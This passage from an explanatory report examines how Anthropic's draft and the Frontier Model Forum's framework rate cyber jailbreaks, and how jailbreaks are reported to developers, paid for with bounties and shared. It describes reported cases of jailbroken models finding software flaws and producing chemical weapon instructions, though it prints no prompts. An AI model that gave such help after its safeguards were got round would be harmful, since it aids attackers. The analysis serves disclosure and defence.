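The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed in November with version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

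They use the same four dimensions under slightly different names. The Forum scores each from 0 to 3:

| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model is about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
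| Ease of deployment | A person with a lot of knowledge has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure how serious the jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely someone is to find and use it. The Forum adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical.

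Capability gain matters most in both systems. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. In the Forum's framework, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. This prevents a well-known jailbreak that yields nothing useful from getting a high rating merely because many people can use it.

Anthropic separates capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, from how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into an attack. This ease of deployment concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak might produce work that would impress a professional hacker but take an experienced jailbreaker days to operate. The capability gain is lower if the model produces many wrong leads and only an expert can pick out the right one, because the attacker still needs the expertise to judge them.

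Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a guarded model search programs for flaws when it should refuse. The technique works on many programs but only for this task, and it takes a skilled user several tries. The researcher needed weeks of expensive testing to find it. A grader using the Forum's scale might score three versions of the case like this:

| Dimension | Finds only flaws that free tools also find | Finds flaws other tools miss, reported privately | Finds flaws other tools miss, posted online |
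|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 7 |

In the first version, the capability gain of zero overrides the other scores, so the jailbreak gets the lowest rating despite its two points. Amazon's technique would fit this version if Anthropic's tests are right. In the third, the researcher raises the score from 4 to 7 just by posting the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft ties the score to publicity more directly, with zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential and full marks if it is public. Under either system, someone who adds a working jailbreak to a public catalogue makes it more severe, at least until developers fix it.

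In Anthropic's draft, a grader can raise the level set by the sum but not lower it. A grader might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon.

### When a lower score means less danger

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available when someone rates it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. A catalogue of severity ratings therefore goes out of date even if the jailbreaks still work.

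The Log4Shell score fell because defenders caught up, but a score can also fall because attackers can get help elsewhere. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by Scale AI on 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. All the closed frontier models did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. An attacker can therefore get some help from an open-weight model that a closed model would give only after a jailbreak.

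If an open model gives equally good help, jailbreaking a closed model adds little, and a low score is right. But the low score doesn't mean that anyone is safer, and as open models improve, the same jailbreak could score lower while the harm an attacker can do increases. The scale measures how much difference it would make for a developer to repair its own model, which helps set priorities but doesn't measure the total danger. The 44% also doesn't show how often the open model would have given expert help, because a prohibited answer isn't necessarily a good one.

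Neither set of four dimensions includes how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, although the same technique often works on several. Both sets also omit what the model can access. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that a jailbreak's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than on the technique alone. A jailbreak that would be almost useless in an ordinary chatbot can do damage in an agent connected to a company's customer records.

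### Why the number of jailbreaks says little about risk

The number of jailbreaks in a catalogue is a poor measure of danger when some are much more severe than others. Suppose each level on Anthropic's severity scale is five times as serious as the one below (the company says only "several times"). One CJS-4 jailbreak would then be as serious as 125 at CJS-1, and CJS-0 jailbreaks would add nothing, however many there were. A developer could therefore make its record look better by fixing dozens of trivial jailbreaks while leaving a serious one unfixed.

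Low-rated jailbreaks can still be useful to defenders. Peng and colleagues trained filters on generated variations of a few jailbreaks, where an example was useful if it helped the filter recognise others. A jailbreak that obtained only a harmless answer might serve just as well as one that obtained a dangerous answer, and would be much safer to share. A severity scale helps a developer decide what to repair first and whom to warn. To choose training examples, the developer also needs to know how a jailbreak works and how it differs from those already collected.

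### Bounties, open channels and closed doors

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave described what happens when an outsider tries to report a jailbreak. They know the subject from experience but also have a stake in it, because Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both offered bounties for jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even those it had already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

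There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but permanent silence is harder to justify once the jailbreak no longer works. The agreements also left unclear whether a participant could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the terms. One who was interested in the work said that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask".

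Anthropic set up a much more open channel after the Fable 5 suspension. Anyone can report a suspected cyber jailbreak of that model through HackerOne without signing a confidentiality agreement. Reporters may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover weapons.

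Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since the government had acted over a cyber jailbreak and not a biological one. The timing makes that plausible, but the subjects also differ in ways that could justify different rules. Defenders can patch a software flaw after a jailbroken model reveals it, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. This is a reason to limit what people who find jailbreaks publish about weapons, but not to make it hard for them to tell the developer.

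Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they had. SpaceXAI told people to email its safety team instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

### Google's case for reporting inside the product

Google thinks jailbreaks take long-term work to repair, so it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead of a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can sometimes be enough to repair one.

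Evidence supports both positions. Peng and colleagues' filter blocked most variants of a jailbreak strategy after training on one example of it, and Anthropic had a new filter for Amazon's technique within 18 days. But Gemini 2.5 remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted, even after Google trained it on thousands of attacks. A company may be able to add a filter in days but still need years to correct the underlying weakness.

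A long repair gives a developer more reason to want early and detailed reports, so Google's conclusion doesn't follow even if it is right about how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools and found them unsuitable for such reports. One lets users give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, and another lets them report unlawful content. Neither has a place to explain the method that produced the answer and would probably produce many others. Google also doesn't promise to act on a report.

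### Legal risk for testers and developers

Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Software companies often promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their disclosure rules, which is known as safe harbour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not clearly cover people who test for jailbreaks if the company excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. A researcher acting in good faith may therefore have less protection when reporting a jailbreak than when reporting an ordinary bug in the same product.

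Developers also face a legal risk. In 2024 legal scholars warned that a company might avoid documenting its model's dangers because people who later sued could use the record to show negligence. This risk could give a company a reason not to answer a report, although a report might also go unanswered because the safety team is overworked. Rules that protected only the testers would not remove the developers' legal risk.

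Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower confidentiality agreements. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their criteria for severity, and an independent expert could hear appeals against a developer's severity rating. Wei and colleagues published in much the same way in 2023.

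### Sharing among companies and with governments

Developers can also exchange jailbreaks privately. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether jailbreaks reported to one member usually reach the others.

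After the suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. It also agreed to take part in a government clearinghouse that collects reports of cybersecurity vulnerabilities and passes them to those who need them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had established the clearinghouse.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would check the identity of anyone reporting a jailbreak, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would pay the researcher a bounty funded by the developers and help them publish. It would also release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took.

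Those figures would fill a large gap in the evidence. Researchers could use them to see whether private reports lead to lasting repairs, and whether outsiders independently report jailbreaks that a developer already knows about. Rescorla had wanted to know how often people independently find software flaws that are already known.

In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities released a first piece of the system, an open-source tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities directly into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and can't make developers respond.

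A central collection of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves. MLCommons takes a similar risk by keeping a private collection of attacks, but it doesn't need to send them to competing companies. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by giving each developer only what it needs to reproduce the flaw, and by storing the most harmful answers separately or not at all.

The Fable 5 case also suggests that if the clearinghouse notified governments and developers at the same time, officials might act on a report before anyone had established how serious it was. Developers who feared another suspension would then have a reason not to take part. An agreed severity scale could help, but only if officials also agreed in advance what they would do at each level. Anthropic has said it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most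 severe class. But neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it, sets a level at which a government should suspend a model.
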